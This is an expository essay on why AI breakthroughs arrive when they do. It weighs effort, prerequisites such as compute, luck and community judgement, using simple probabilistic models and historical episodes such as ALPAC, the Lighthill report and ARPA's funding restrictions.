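# What decides when breakthroughs in AI research come, beyond funding and effort

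## The question, and a short outline of the field

Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) try to make computers do things for which people need intelligence, such as proving a theorem, following speech or recognising what a photograph shows. They have solved some problems within a few years and others only after decades. Funding and the number of researchers explain part of that timing. Historians, sociologists and AI researchers have proposed other causes, including missing equipment, missing ideas, luck, and researchers' opinions about which ideas are worth considering.

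The standard puzzle is why neural networks took so long to catch on. A neural network is a program made of many simple connected units that learns from examples. *Learning representations by back-propagating errors* (Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams, 1986) described a procedure for training such networks that developers still use. Yet neural networks remained marginal until the 2010s, as the historian Thomas Haigh writes, following the journalist Cade Metz, in *Between the Booms* (Communications of the ACM). That changed in 2012, when a neural network called AlexNet won a contest for recognising images. *Neurons spike back* (Cardon, Cointet and Mazières, 2018), a social history of the field, quotes a computer vision researcher who recalled that, at the announcement, someone asked Yann LeCun, a pioneer of these networks, whether the winning models really differed from the ones he had invented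 in the 1980s. He replied that they were exactly the same. The story is second-hand and slightly oversimplified, since by Haigh's account several groups had developed new algorithms and new types of network in the meantime, but the central method was 26 years old.

A *breakthrough* is a result that makes a problem solvable, or a method usable, where earlier attempts had failed. A *hard open problem* is a clearly stated problem that competent people have worked on without solving. A *prerequisite* is something a solution needs but that work on the problem doesn't itself produce, such as computing power, data or an earlier idea. *Conceptual readiness* means that the ideas a solution builds on exist and the people working on the problem know them.

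An example from *The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020) shows why both halves of that last definition matter. Charles Babbage designed a programmable computer, the analytical engine, in 1837. He never built it, in part because he had difficulty making parts that were precise enough, so a prerequisite was missing. When electronics made such machines practical in the 1940s, engineers had to rediscover century-old ideas such as memory and conditional branching, because Babbage's work had not been passed down to them.

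### Symbolic AI, neural networks and language models

*Symbolic AI* means programs that manipulate symbols by rules written by people. An early one was the Logic Theorist, which Allen Newell and Herbert Simon devised in the mid-1950s to prove theorems of logic. As Communications of the ACM's *Conjoined Twins* describes, it treated reasoning as a tree of possible steps and used rules of thumb to cut off unpromising branches. The "expert systems" of the 1980s stored the knowledge of a profession, such as medicine, as rules. The most ambitious symbolic program, Douglas Lenat's Cyc, aimed at common sense in general. It had 24.5 million rules by 2017 and was still nowhere near general intelligence, according to IEEE Spectrum's *The Turbulent Past and Uncertain Future of Artificial Intelligence*.

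Each unit in a neural network takes in some numbers, multiplies each by a *weight*, adds up the results and passes on a signal that depends on the sum. What the network does depends on these weights, not on rules that someone has written. The psychologist Frank Rosenblatt's Mark I Perceptron, of the late 1950s, had a camera of 400 pixels, 512 adjustable weights and eight outputs. With only one layer of weights between input and output, such a machine could recognise only a limited range of patterns. Adding further "hidden" layers removed the limit, but because many paths then led to each output, it was hard to tell which weights had caused an error.

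*Training* is the process of finding good weights from examples, and back-propagation is an answer to that difficulty. Suppose that the network gives outputs y for an example whose correct outputs are d. A common measure of the error is

E = ½ Σ (y − d)²

The procedure starts at the output and works backwards, layer by layer, to find how much E would change if each weight w rose slightly. That quantity is the slope ∂E/∂w. It then moves every weight a small step ε in the direction that lowers the error:

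change in w = −ε · ∂E/∂w

Rumelhart and colleagues stressed that repeating these small corrections over many examples leads the hidden units to represent useful features of the task, even though nobody has specified those features.

*Compute* is the amount of calculation, counted in arithmetic operations. Each training step takes a few operations per weight for each example, so training a simple network with ten times as many weights on ten times as many examples takes roughly a hundred times the compute. This is why compute and data come up so often as candidates for what was missing after 1986.

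A *language model* is a program that estimates which word is likely to come next in a text. It can write by choosing one word after another. The large language models behind products such as ChatGPT are neural networks trained on enormous collections of text. Their usual design, the transformer, comes from a 2017 paper by Google researchers. Communications of the ACM's *Artificial Intelligence Then and Now* credits the transformer with making training on many parallel processors more effective.

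John McCarthy coined the term "artificial intelligence" in 1955, in a proposal for a workshop held at Dartmouth College in the summer of 1956. Symbolic AI dominated from the 1960s to the 1980s. Many accounts date a first *AI winter*, a sharp fall in AI funding and interest, to 1974–1980, but Haigh disputes it in *There Was No ‘First AI Winter’* (Communications of the ACM). Expert systems boomed in the early and mid-1980s, and an undisputed winter followed, lasting into the 1990s. Statistical methods spread during the 1990s and 2000s, neural networks took over in the 2010s, and the boom in language models that began with ChatGPT in November 2022 was still under way in 2026.

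### Four explanations of timing

The simplest explanation is that a problem is solved when enough able people, with enough money, have worked on it for long enough. Herbert Simon held a strong version of this view, in which scientific discovery is ordinary problem-solving. Simonton's *Creativity in Science* recounts an informal test that Simon ran over lunch. On eight occasions, he told a colleague who was good at applied mathematics that he had data which followed a straight line at small values and an exponential curve at large ones, and asked for one smooth formula to fit the whole range. Within minutes, five of the eight found the formula for black-body radiation, for which Max Planck had received a Nobel Prize. But Simon had already done much of the work by choosing the problem, supplying clean data and implying that a formula was worth looking for.

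Perhaps a breakthrough's date depends on when its prerequisites arrive, like the ones Simon brought to lunch. The sociologist Robert Merton argued in 1961, in a passage that Simonton quotes, that discoveries become "virtually inevitable" as the necessary knowledge accumulates and enough investigators turn to the problem. Effort matters in this account, but extra people achieve little before the prerequisites exist. For AI, the prerequisites include machines and data as well as knowledge.

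Luck may matter more than either. Simonton lists 23 discoveries and inventions in which accident had a part, among them X-rays, penicillin and Teflon. In some cases people found something they were not looking for, and in others they found what they wanted by an unplanned route. In his own theory, discovery is a process of chance combination. He treats chance as the primary cause, and logic, genius and the spirit of the times mainly as influences that help or constrain it. If he is right, two fields with the same money and the same prerequisites could reach the same result many years apart. His view is partly compatible with Merton's, since prerequisites could determine the decade in which a discovery comes while accident determines the year.

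The remaining explanation is the judgement of the research community, meaning what its members will take seriously, teach, publish and fund. Cardon and colleagues write that the symbolic school long "mocked and ostracized" neural networks. Haigh reports in another column for Communications of the ACM that the major AI textbooks of the late 1970s and early 1980s dealt only with symbolic methods. The most widely adopted one, by Patrick Winston, never mentioned neural networks. Yet Winston, the longtime director of MIT's AI laboratory, specialised in machine learning and computer vision, two areas in which neural networks later triumphed. Students who learned the field from such books had little reason to work on neural networks.

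Winston later gave a different reason for the delay. In Discover's *We Almost Gave Up On Building Artificial Brains*, he says there were "no impressive results until computers grew up". If the machines of 1980 could not have trained a useful network, leaving the subject out of the textbook did the field little harm. If they could have done so with more care and more researchers, the omission was one cause of the delay. The sequence of events alone is consistent with both accounts.

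### Why the explanations are hard to separate

Money buys compute and data as well as people. OpenAI reportedly spent more than $100 million on training GPT-4, released in 2023, and a historian could count that sum as effort or as a prerequisite. The graphics chips on which AlexNet ran also fit more than one category. Companies had developed them for video games, so for AI researchers they were a prerequisite that arrived by luck. Hooker calls this a "hardware fluke".

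All four explanations apply at once to speech recognition at IBM. In the 1970s most people who wrote language programs thought a machine would need knowledge of the world to make sense of a sentence. A group at IBM under Fred Jelinek instead used a statistical model of which word tends to follow which, and calculated the probabilities from a large body of text. Such text was hard to find before the Web. The group's best supply was 100 million machine-readable words of legal documents, which IBM had transcribed while defending itself against an antitrust suit. By 1984 the system could transcribe speech from a vocabulary of five thousand words, though a mainframe took a night to process each sentence. By about 1992 statistical methods had displaced hand-written rules in mainstream language research.

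IBM's budget counts as effort, and the company had a commercial motive because it wanted new uses for its mainframes. The mainframes and the text were prerequisites, and the lawsuit was luck. The group's freedom from the prevailing view was a matter of judgement, and it may have helped that IBM did not regard the work as AI. Without any one of these, the breakthrough would probably have come at a different time, but nobody can say how different.

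Judgement and prerequisites also affect each other over time. Hooker uses the term *hardware lottery* for cases where an idea succeeds because it suits the available machines and software, whether or not it is better than its rivals. By the figures she cites, a new generation of chip costs $30–80 million and takes two to three years to develop, and it pays off only if it is used for more than three years. Chip makers therefore design for methods that already have many users. Her example is capsule networks, an alternative design for computer vision whose operations run reasonably well on ordinary processors but very badly on the specialised chips built for standard networks. A researcher who tries such a design and gets slow, poor results may blame the idea for a problem caused by the chip.

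*First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) draws on the philosopher of science Thomas Kuhn to add that the dominant way of thinking shapes the development of new tools. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) applies the worry to current language models, suggesting that chips optimised for transformers could lead researchers to neglect text diffusion, in which a model refines a whole passage over several rounds. This is still a conjecture. The broader argument does imply that a missing prerequisite can result from an earlier judgement, in which case a delay can't be clearly attributed to one or the other.

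### What the evidence can show

Histories based on archives and interviews can establish who knew what, who paid, and in what order things happened. They cannot show what would have happened under other conditions, because there is no second history to compare. Hooker, who argues that hardware was decisive, concedes that it is hard to model whether an idea would have succeeded on different machines. Witnesses also have a stake in how the history is told. LeCun, Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton wrote in 2015 that mainstream researchers had "largely forsaken" convolutional networks, the type used in AlexNet, until 2012. Jürgen Schmidhuber, in *Critique of Paper by "Deep Learning Conspiracy" (Nature 521 p 436)*, calls this misleading and points to a prominent 2011 contest in recognising traffic signs, where such networks had already done better than people. All four men led groups that developed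 neural networks.

Counting publications relies less on anyone's memory, but the result depends on the sample. Cardon and colleagues searched the Web of Science, a database of scholarly publications, and found 65,522 symbolic publications using terms such as "expert system", "Lisp" and "theorem prover", and 106,278 neural network publications using terms such as "perceptron" and "artificial neural network". They compared how many publications in each group were cited over time and found that neural networks were clearly dominant again from the mid-1990s, about fifteen years before Haigh and Metz say neural networks stopped being marginal.

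Both may be right. The search covered every discipline, so an engineer's paper that only applied a small network counted as much as any other, and much of the work on networks was done in engineering schools, away from the leading AI laboratories. The symbolic terms could also fall out of use faster than the methods. Haigh notes that companies renamed rule-based programs "business logic" in the 1990s, so a search for "expert system" would miss them.

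Experiments come closest to supplying the missing control group. A researcher can run an old method on a modern computer, or with modern data, and measure how much better it does. This tests whether compute or data was the obstacle, but researchers can't rerun a grant committee's decisions or teach a past generation of students from different textbooks. The experimenter also knows which old method turned out to be worth trying, an advantage similar to the one Simon's colleagues had at lunch.

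Economic measurements relate the number of researchers, or the money spent on them, to the rate of improvement in some technology. They bear most directly on the explanation from effort. Because they average over many advances, most of them small, they provide little information about when any single breakthrough comes. Survival statistics track a list of open problems to estimate the *hazard rate*, the chance per year that a problem still open is solved in that year. The estimate applies to problems like those on the list, and people tend to list problems already famous for going unsolved. The record of past forecasts can show how well the people closest to a problem foresaw its solution, and whether they expected it too early or too late. A failed forecast does not by itself show whether the forecaster misjudged the effort, overlooked a prerequisite or had bad luck.

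## Theory: how the date of a breakthrough could depend on more than effort

A model can show how much extra researchers would matter if nothing else changed, which the historical record cannot. The simplest models leave out most of what happens in a real field, but they quantify the effects of luck, the time taken by steps that must happen in sequence, and missing prerequisites. Each implies a different pattern of breakthrough dates.

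### Independent search

Suppose that N researchers work on a problem separately, and that each has the same small chance r of solving it in any given year. The hazard rate is then about Nr, and the average wait is

mean wait = 1 / (Nr) years

If each of 100 researchers (N) has a one in 2,000 chance per year (r) of solving a problem, the mean wait is 20 years. The chance that the problem is still open after t years is e^(−Nrt). One case in ten ends within 2.1 years, half end within 14, and one in ten lasts more than 46. The people, budget and difficulty are the same in every case, so these differences in timing are entirely due to luck.

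Doubling the number of researchers halves each of these waits. Effort therefore matters a great deal on average, but it is a poor predictor of who will solve a particular problem first. If two countries work on the same problem and one has twice as many researchers, the other still solves it first one time in three.

In this model, past failure doesn't bring success any closer, so after 30 fruitless years the expected further wait is still 20 years. But that assumes people know r, and in practice a long run of failure is evidence that r is lower than they thought. Suppose half of all problems take 5 years on average, the other half take 50, and nobody can tell them apart at the start. The expected wait for a new problem is 27.5 years. A problem still open after 20 years almost certainly belongs to the harder half, and its expected further wait is about 49 years.

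Scherer (1966), in *Time-Cost Tradeoffs in Uncertain Empirical Research Projects*, uses a close relative of this model. A laboratory tries N technical approaches, each of which fails with probability q, so the chance that at least one works is

P = 1 − q^N

If ten approaches each have a 20 percent chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 89 percent. The formula assumes that the approaches succeed or fail independently. Scherer doubts that they do within a single organisation, where everyone tends to follow the conceptual line that its professional leaders favour. If all ten approaches rest on one idea, and that idea has a 20 percent chance of being right, the chance of success can't exceed 20 percent. N is then closer to the number of distinct ideas being tried than to the number of people, so a field whose textbooks teach only one method may have a very small N even with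 thousands of researchers.

### Serial stages

With enough independent searchers, the expected wait in the first model shrinks to a few days. Standard economic models of growth make a similar assumption. *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (Trammell, 2026) calls that assumption implausible. Trammell, an economist at Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, imagines a team trying to raise productivity at a robot factory. No number of today's engineers could double it in ten minutes, because they would have to find, install and test an improvement, probably several times over.

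Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety non-profit, gives an example about alignment, the problem of making an AI system reliably pursue the goals its makers intend. He supposes that solving it takes 1,000 person-years of research. Of these, 900 come in five-year chunks that different people can do at the same time. The other 100 form four chunks of 25 years each, and adding people does not shorten any of them.

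Suppose a research problem consists of four chunks that each take one person 25 years and 180 chunks that each take one person five years, and no chunk can be split between people. Ten people would need a century to finish, and twenty would need 50 years. Forty could finish in 25 years, with four of them taking a long chunk each and the other 36 doing five short chunks each. With 4,000 people, the work would still take 25 years, because 180 of them would finish the short chunks in five years, four would work on the long ones, and the other 3,816 would have nothing to do. Soares argues that if advanced AI is 26 years away, anything that brings it two years closer is fatal, even if it delivers all 900 years of the parallel research, because the long chunks could no longer be finished in time.

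Computer designers know the same limit. *How Amdahl's low restricts supercomputer applications and building ever bigger supercomputers* (2017) quotes Gene Amdahl's 1967 remark that the sequential part of a computation sets an upper limit on throughput. If a share s of the work lies on the longest chain of steps, extra workers can't speed up the whole job by more than a factor of 1/s. In Soares's example, s is 25/1,000, so no number of people can finish the job more than 40 times as fast as one person.

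Soares explains why research might contain 25-year chunks by pointing to Einstein's general relativity and Alexander Grothendieck's rebuilding of algebraic geometry, which he thinks required one person to spend years reworking the basic concepts. He also thinks that technical fields often grow up around slightly wrong concepts. A new generation then learns the field's tools, is young enough to see the problem differently, and replaces the concepts. If a field needs three such rounds, five years won't be enough, however large and well funded it becomes. The argument relies on selected episodes, nearly all in mathematics and theoretical physics. Soares presents the 25 years as part of a toy model and doesn't base the figure on measurement.

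Some readers objected on this ground, noting that engineering divides up much more easily than theory and that technology has advanced quickly in wartime. One answer is that engineers can divide the work only once somebody knows what to build. *Desiderata of good problems to hand off to AIs*, a January 2026 essay, makes a similar distinction. It calls research parallel when people can make progress on many threads with little overlap, and serial when a central bottleneck must be resolved first and is hard to divide, for example because nobody understands it well enough. On that definition, the serial time a problem needs depends partly on how well people understand it, so work that nobody can divide today may become divisible later.

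Trammell builds this possibility into his model. He calls anything that helps people divide research, coordinate it and combine the results "parallelization technology". An accurate simulator of the factory's assembly line would let engineers test many changes at once, and software that coordinates teams of AI agents lets one project use more compute at a time. Such tools raise the number of researchers a field can usefully absorb. Trammell suspects that they have usually improved fast enough that progress was limited more by a shortage of research inputs than by how many researchers could usefully work at once. If so, serial floors explain less of the past than Soares's example might suggest. But this is Trammell's impression, and he writes that the number of researchers a field can absorb has barely been studied. He proposes giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same well-defined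 problem for a fixed period, to find the point at which additional agents mostly duplicate work.

AI experiments also have a minimum duration, because some calculations in any training run must wait for the results of earlier ones. More chips allow more runs at the same time, but finishing a single run sooner takes a technical advance such as faster chips.

Another reply is that even if a chunk can't be divided, more teams can attempt it. A funder could back a hundred small teams, or a thousand, expecting one percent to succeed. At those odds, 100 independent teams have a 63 percent chance of at least one success, and 300 teams have a 95 percent chance. Extra attempts also save some time when the length of a chunk varies. Suppose an attempt takes anywhere from 15 to 35 years, with every length equally likely. One team needs 25 years on average, the fastest of ten needs 16.8, and the fastest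 of a hundred needs 15.2. The first few extra teams save years, but later ones save little because no attempt can take less than 15 years.

These figures again hold only if the teams differ. Trammell suggests that one Einstein working alongside one Bohr may have advanced quantum mechanics faster than a hundred copies of Einstein would have. He worries about AI systems that do research, because copies of one model share the same biases. A human field whose members all had the same training would have a milder form of the problem.

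### A prerequisite that grows by itself

Suppose now that a method works only with 1,000 times as much compute as a research group can afford today. More work on the same method doesn't bring the date forward. Since 1,000 is almost exactly ten doublings, the wait is

wait = doubling time × log₂(1,000) ≈ doubling time × 10

The method becomes usable in about 20 years if compute doubles every two years, and in about 5 years if it doubles every six months.

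The two-year figure is close to Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles roughly every two years, and computing power with it. *Signed Network Structural Analysis and Applications with a Focus on Balance Theory* (2019) describes the law as remarkably accurate from 1965 to 2013, with slower growth since. Other authors use a doubling time of 18 months for the computing power available at a given price, which would make the wait 15 years.

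When machines improve this quickly, doing nothing can be the fastest plan. Gottbrath and colleagues at Steward Observatory worked this out in *The Effects of Moore's Law and Slacking on Large Computations* (1999). By their rule, as *Computational Asteroseismology* reports it, nobody should start a calculation on present machines if it would take longer than 26 months. *Simulations* (2012) gives a formula for the gain. A calculation that takes τ years on today's computer takes τ·e^(−t/2.17) years on one bought t years from now, so the total time is

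total = t + τ · e^(−t/2.17)

If a calculation would take 20 years on a current computer, the best plan is to wait 4.8 years, buy a new computer and finish 2.2 years later, 13 years ahead of a rival who started at once. A historian who found nobody working on the calculation during those 4.8 years could easily conclude that it had been neglected, when waiting was the sensible choice. The formula depends on Moore's law, though, which *Simulations* calls an extrapolation that will fail at some point.

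Training compute has grown faster than falling prices alone would allow, largely because of increased spending. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) cites a 2024 finding by Rahman and Owen of Epoch AI that the training compute of notable AI models had been doubling roughly every six months, or quadrupling every year. If the compute available at a fixed price doubles every 18 months, it grows by a factor of only 1.6 a year. The remaining factor of about 2.5 must come mainly from bigger budgets, perhaps with some help from longer training runs. Over five years, that factor would multiply a budget by about 100, raising the cost of a training run from GPT-4's $100 million to $10 billion. A method that needs about 1,000 times more compute would then become usable after 5 years, compared with 15 years if budgets stayed flat. The earlier date depends on investors being willing to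 keep increasing budgets at this rate, so only part of the growth in compute happens without extra spending.

Better methods also lower the threshold. *Signed Network Structural Analysis* has an example from outside AI, an optimisation problem on networks. Even the slowest of its three new formulations solved the test cases 30 to 333 times faster than the best program of 2010. It attributes a factor of 16 to better hardware, which leaves a factor of roughly 2 to 20 for better methods, so methods can matter as much as hardware. If better methods cut the requirement from 1,000 times today's compute to 100 times, the wait falls from 20 years to 13, assuming compute doubles every two years.

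Forecasters also have to guess the threshold in advance. If their estimate is ten times too low, the forecast will be 6.6 years too early when compute doubles every two years, but only 1.7 years too early when it quadruples every year. Faster growth in compute therefore makes dates easier to forecast, provided compute is what's missing.

### Parallel paths

Economists who studied weapons projects around 1960 asked whether a sponsor should try several approaches at once or one after another when nobody knows which will work. In *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts*, written for the RAND Corporation, Nelson (1959) argued that the Air Force would gain most from parallel projects when it sought a large technical advance, when it was very unsure which alternative was best, and when prototypes cost little compared with the whole system.

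Nelson illustrated the point in 1961 with the example of a new fighter aircraft, which Scherer reworks in *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited* (2011). A prototype costs $10 million and takes 20 months to build and test. The test has a 40 percent chance of revealing a good design, which needs another $50 million and 20 months to develop. Otherwise the design is poor and needs another $100 million and 50 months. The sponsor develops a poor design only if none of the prototypes turns out to be good.

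| Strategy | Expected cost | Expected time |
|---|---|---|
| One prototype | $90.0 million | 58.0 months |
| Two at once | $88.0 million | 50.8 months |
| Three at once | $90.8 million | 46.5 months |
| Four at once | $96.5 million | 43.9 months |
| Five at once | $103.9 million | 42.3 months |
| Up to three, one after another | $80.4 million | 65.7 months |

A second prototype saves both time and money, because it often spares the sponsor an expensive poor design. After that, each additional prototype saves time at a higher cost per month. The third saves 4.3 months at about $650,000 a month, and the fifth saves a month and a half at nearly $5 million a month. If a month's delay costs the Air Force $1 million, the best number of prototypes is three. The total time can't fall below 40 months however many prototypes there are, because even a good design has to go through two stages of 20 months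 each.

Scherer criticizes Nelson for comparing parallel plans only with a single try. A patient sponsor could build one prototype, abandon it if it is poor, and then build another. With up to three tries, one after another, the expected cost falls to $80.4 million, less than for any of the parallel plans, but the expected time rises to almost 66 months.

Scherer's 1966 paper describes the same exchange of money for time when there are many approaches, each unlikely to work. If 60 approaches each have a 5 percent chance of success and cost $1,000, running them all in one period costs $60,000. Running ten per period for up to six periods, and stopping at the first success, takes an average of 2.4 periods and costs about $24,000 on average. The chance of eventual success is 95 percent either way. Scherer found that the larger the yearly benefit from having the solution, the more approaches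 a sponsor should run at once.

American officials made that choice during the Second World War. According to Scherer, they initially supported five ways of producing material for an atomic bomb, at an estimated $100 million each, and carried four of them into production. In December 1941 the favourites were gaseous diffusion and the centrifuge. The centrifuge proved too difficult, and they cancelled its plant in November 1942. If they had funded only their two favourites, half the effort would have gone into a method that failed, though low-income countries later preferred it.

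Parallel work is also useful when successes differ in value. In the samples that Scherer cites, the most profitable tenth of innovations earned between 48 and 93 percent of all profits. He simulated this with a dartboard of 100 payoffs, most of them small and a few enormous. At $6,000 a throw, a player with perfect aim would throw 22 darts, while a player throwing at random did best on average with 50. Scherer cautions that the results at this price were somewhat erratic. Still, people who can't tell in advance which ideas are valuable may have good reason to try many more of them than people who can.

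Competition can produce variety in research without a central plan. *Rivalry and the Excessive Allocation of Resources to Research* uses a probability model to show that uncertainty justifies some duplication, but that competing firms may duplicate more work than is useful.

By Nelson's criteria, neural networks around 1980 look like a second path worth funding. The possible advance was large, and a small network was cheap compared with a finished industrial system. But in his fighter example, Nelson assumes that a prototype shows whether the design is good. If Winston was right that networks could produce nothing impressive until computers became more powerful, a test in 1980 would have made a good design look poor, and a sponsor who followed Nelson's rule would have dropped it. When a prerequisite is missing, cheap early tests can mislead, and parallel funding helps only if the sponsor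 keeps paying for an approach that seems to be failing.

### What each model predicts

One long delay is compatible with all four models, so only patterns across many dates can tell them apart.

If independent search is the main process, the wait for a solution should vary enormously between problems of similar difficulty, and a field that doubles in size should solve them about twice as fast. Near-ties, in which somebody else finds the answer independently within a year of the first discovery, should be uncommon. When the mean wait is 20 years, the chance of one is only about 5 percent. Frequent near-ties would suggest that something had recently made the problem easier, so multiple discovery can serve as a test of conceptual readiness. The test has to allow for the number of people working on the problem, because if there are enough of them to bring the mean wait down to two years, near-ties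 would occur 39 percent of the time with no change in readiness.

Serial stages should produce a series of intermediate results, each of which depends on the one before. A sudden rise in funding would bring the easier results forward but hardly change the date of the hardest. Cuts might not change that date either. In Soares's example, a field that shrank from 4,000 people to 40 would lose no time if the four working on the long chunks kept their jobs, but losing even one of those four could delay the breakthrough by decades.

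If a breakthrough depends on a growing prerequisite, such as computing power or data, methods fail for years and then succeed almost unchanged, in several places, soon after there is enough of it. LeCun's reply that the winning networks of 2012 were exactly those of the 1980s describes this pattern. Haigh's correction, that several groups had developed new algorithms in between, is closer to serial stages, where the steps have to be done in order.

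If parallel paths matter, breakthroughs should come earlier in fields whose sponsors backed several approaches, and some should come from approaches that most experts had ranked low. There should also be other solutions that work but that nobody needs any more. For example, Edison is said to have tested 1,600 materials for the filament of his electric lamp, and the carbon filament he chose was not the only one that eventually worked.

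## Historical records of the 1960s and 1970s: did funding cuts stop progress?

If effort decides when breakthroughs come, a deep funding cut should delay them. The supposed first AI winter, from 1974 to 1980, seems to be a test of this. In the usual story, researchers such as Herbert Simon promised too much, sponsors lost patience, and the field shrank. The story is based mainly on an American report on machine translation (1966), a British report on AI (1973) and a law that tied American defence research to military needs. Some versions also include Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert's 1969 book on the limits of perceptrons.

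According to TWiT's *Why "Artificial Intelligence" Is Mostly a Marketing Term*, a summary of an interview with Thomas Haigh, the phrase "AI winter" dates from the mid-1980s, and panelists in the early discussions didn't mention a previous winter. Insiders, especially from MIT, began describing the late 1970s as a general retreat only in the 1990s.

### The report on machine translation

In October 1963, the US Defense Department, the National Science Foundation (NSF) and the CIA asked the National Academy of Sciences for advice on automatic translation research, which they had funded for about a decade. The Academy set up the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC), chaired by John Pierce of Bell Telephone Laboratories.

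ALPAC's *Language and Machines* (1966) defined machine translation as producing useful text without human help. The committee concluded that, by this definition, nobody had translated general scientific writing by machine or would do so soon. After eight years of work, a project at Georgetown University still needed people to correct its output, and the corrected translations cost more and took slightly longer than ordinary human ones. In a test with Russian physics papers, people who read uncorrected machine output were 21 percent slower than readers of a human translation, and their comprehension was 29 percent lower. Even readers of corrected output were 11 percent slower, and their comprehension was 13 percent lower.

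The committee also doubted that the government needed the machines. About 500 translators were looking for work through the federal employment service in Washington, which had no requests for full-time translators.

According to Hutchins (1996), the ALPAC report ended substantial American funding of machine translation for about twenty years, and interest in the subject became almost shameful. Some work continued, for example at Wayne State University, according to the translation company Pangeanic. The decline had probably begun before the report came out in November 1966. Nelson (1967), a writer for *Science* (not the economist in the fighter example), found only a few American institutions still working on machine translation, among them Georgetown, the University of Texas and the CIA.

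ALPAC had not wanted to end research on language. Some of the Academy's reviewers feared that readers would think it had, so Pierce wrote a supplementary statement. He proposed $2.5–3 million a year for computational linguistics, the study of language with computers, at four or five centres. He argued that the work had to be fairly large because small experiments had been "seriously deceptive".

In 1954, Georgetown and IBM demonstrated a program that translated short, selected sentences about such things as the price of crude oil. Its translations were easier to read than those that four systems of the mid-1960s produced from an ordinary article on space biology. Unlike the prototypes in Nelson's fighter example, this cheap test misled the sponsors by making a poor method look promising, and they supported it for another decade.

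This episode has the clearest loss of funding of the three. But the sponsors withdrew after years of poor results, so the cut can't explain those results.

### The Lighthill report

In 1971 Brian Flowers, head of the Science Research Council, Britain's main funder of university science, approached Sir James Lighthill, an eminent applied mathematician from outside AI. In the *Lighthill Report* (1972), which the council published the following year, Lighthill says that he agreed to describe how AI looked to a lay person after two months reading its literature.

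Lighthill sorted AI research into three categories. Category A was advanced automation, and category C was the use of computers to study the brain. Category B, the bridge between them, was research aimed at a general science of machine intelligence. He supported A and C but rejected most of B. He praised one program in category B, Terry Winograd's SHRDLU, which followed typed English instructions about toy blocks, but he cautioned against generalizing from one success.

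Accounts differ on how independent Lighthill was. Haigh writes in Communications of the ACM that the council commissioned the report specifically to justify withdrawing funds from Donald Michie's laboratory at Edinburgh, the most important British centre for AI. Agar, a historian who worked from Lighthill's papers, makes a weaker claim in *What is science for?* (2020), that the council gave Lighthill a preliminary steer. The Royal Society's *Brain boxes* (2025) describes that steer as quite strong.

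Agar also finds a motive in Lighthill's own career. Lighthill had always believed that the best research stays close to practical problems. He once delayed a paper on aerodynamic noise for sixteen months to rewrite it for engine designers. Category B had no similar group waiting for its results, so Lighthill might have rated it poorly even if it had been going well.

This weakens the Lighthill report as evidence that British AI had stalled, though Lighthill may have been right even if others steered him. Roger Needham, a Cambridge computer scientist, basically agreed with his conclusions. Christopher Longuet-Higgins, who worked on AI at Edinburgh, agreed that the main justification for the field was what it could reveal about human thought. Michie complained that Lighthill was unqualified and had worked too hastily. The American reviewer John McCarthy thought that anyone who took Lighthill's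 three categories seriously would immediately lose contact with most AI researchers. McCarthy's *Review of "Artificial Intelligence: A General Survey"* also notes that Lighthill named many authors but no specific papers.

Haigh finds it unclear whether the Lighthill report, an attack on one controversial laboratory, caused an international collapse, or how it could have. In the usual account, British support for AI collapsed after the report and funders abroad asked harder questions. Even the report's effects on Edinburgh are disputed. Lighthill claimed in 1982 that it had helped AI there to flourish while Michie "moved to the sidelines", but he was defending his own work. Agar records that in October of that year Needham and the mathematician Peter Swinnerton-Dyer recommended a significant upgrading of Edinburgh's staff and facilities, which suggests that the existing ones were inadequate.

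### The law on military research

AI research in the United States depended heavily on the Pentagon's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA, later DARPA). The agency reportedly spent more on AI in the 1960s than the rest of the world combined, and most of the money went to MIT and Stanford. ARPA supported groups it knew well, without formal competition or any promise of specific results. Haigh writes that Congress ended this practice in 1973 by prohibiting ARPA from funding work that was not directly related to military needs.

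The date is about four years too late. The restriction became law on 19 November 1969, as section 203 of the U.S. Congress' *Public Law 91-121* (1969). It limited the research money authorised in that act to projects with "a direct and apparent relationship to a specific military function or operation".

Senator Mike Mansfield asked the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, to find out what the Pentagon had done about it. GAO's *Implementation of 1970 Defense Procurement Authorization Act* (1970) found that the Army, Navy and Air Force had disqualified 434 of about 6,600 projects. Of these, 220 involved funding for that year, totaling $8.8 million, about 2 percent of the research budget. The Navy dropped a 14-year study of tooth decay, and the Air Force dropped a study of whistling swan migration.

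ARPA disqualified no projects, but the GAO thought it had read the law too generously and questioned several, including one worth nearly $9.6 million to build computer tools for behavioural science. The strict wording also didn't last. In October 1970, Congress required only "a potential relationship" to a military function when it set the terms for paying contractors for their independent research, and the U.S. Code (2011) applies this softer test to all research that the Defense Department finances.

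The law therefore took no projects away from ARPA in its first year, although every project now needed a written statement of its military relevance. ARPA's director told Congress that the agency's real turn towards defence had come earlier, when it reviewed all its projects in late 1967 and early 1968. He had reason to say that ARPA was already doing what Congress wanted. But if he was right, the pressure on the AI laboratories came from the agency's own managers, whose preferences had changed before Congress acted. Haigh agrees that the agency's money came with more conditions in the 1970s than before.

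### A growing field

Haigh argues that AI as a whole kept growing, whatever the large laboratories lost. His main evidence is the membership of SIGART, the AI special interest group of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the professional society for computer scientists. SIGART had 1,241 members in 1973, about twice as many as in 1969, and 3,500 by mid-1978. Its membership grew about 19 percent a year before the Lighthill report and 23 percent a year after it. The ACM as a whole grew by less than half between 1969 and 1978, or under 5 percent a year. By 1978, one in eleven ACM members belonged to SIGART.

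Other evidence also suggests that the field stayed active in the 1970s. Nearly 1,000 people registered for the international AI conference of 1977, and American researchers founded a national association in 1979. In Google's collection of digitised books, the phrase "artificial intelligence" became steadily more common through the 1970s. Its rise paused only in the mid-1960s, which most accounts treat as a golden age.

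These figures measure how many people were interested in AI. SIGART's bulletin described American AI as a few highly visible sites with major efforts, many smaller ones, and a scattering of developers in other fields who thought the work might be useful to them. Membership counts included programmers who joined for the newsletter as well as leading researchers like Minsky, so membership could triple with little change in the number of people doing original research.

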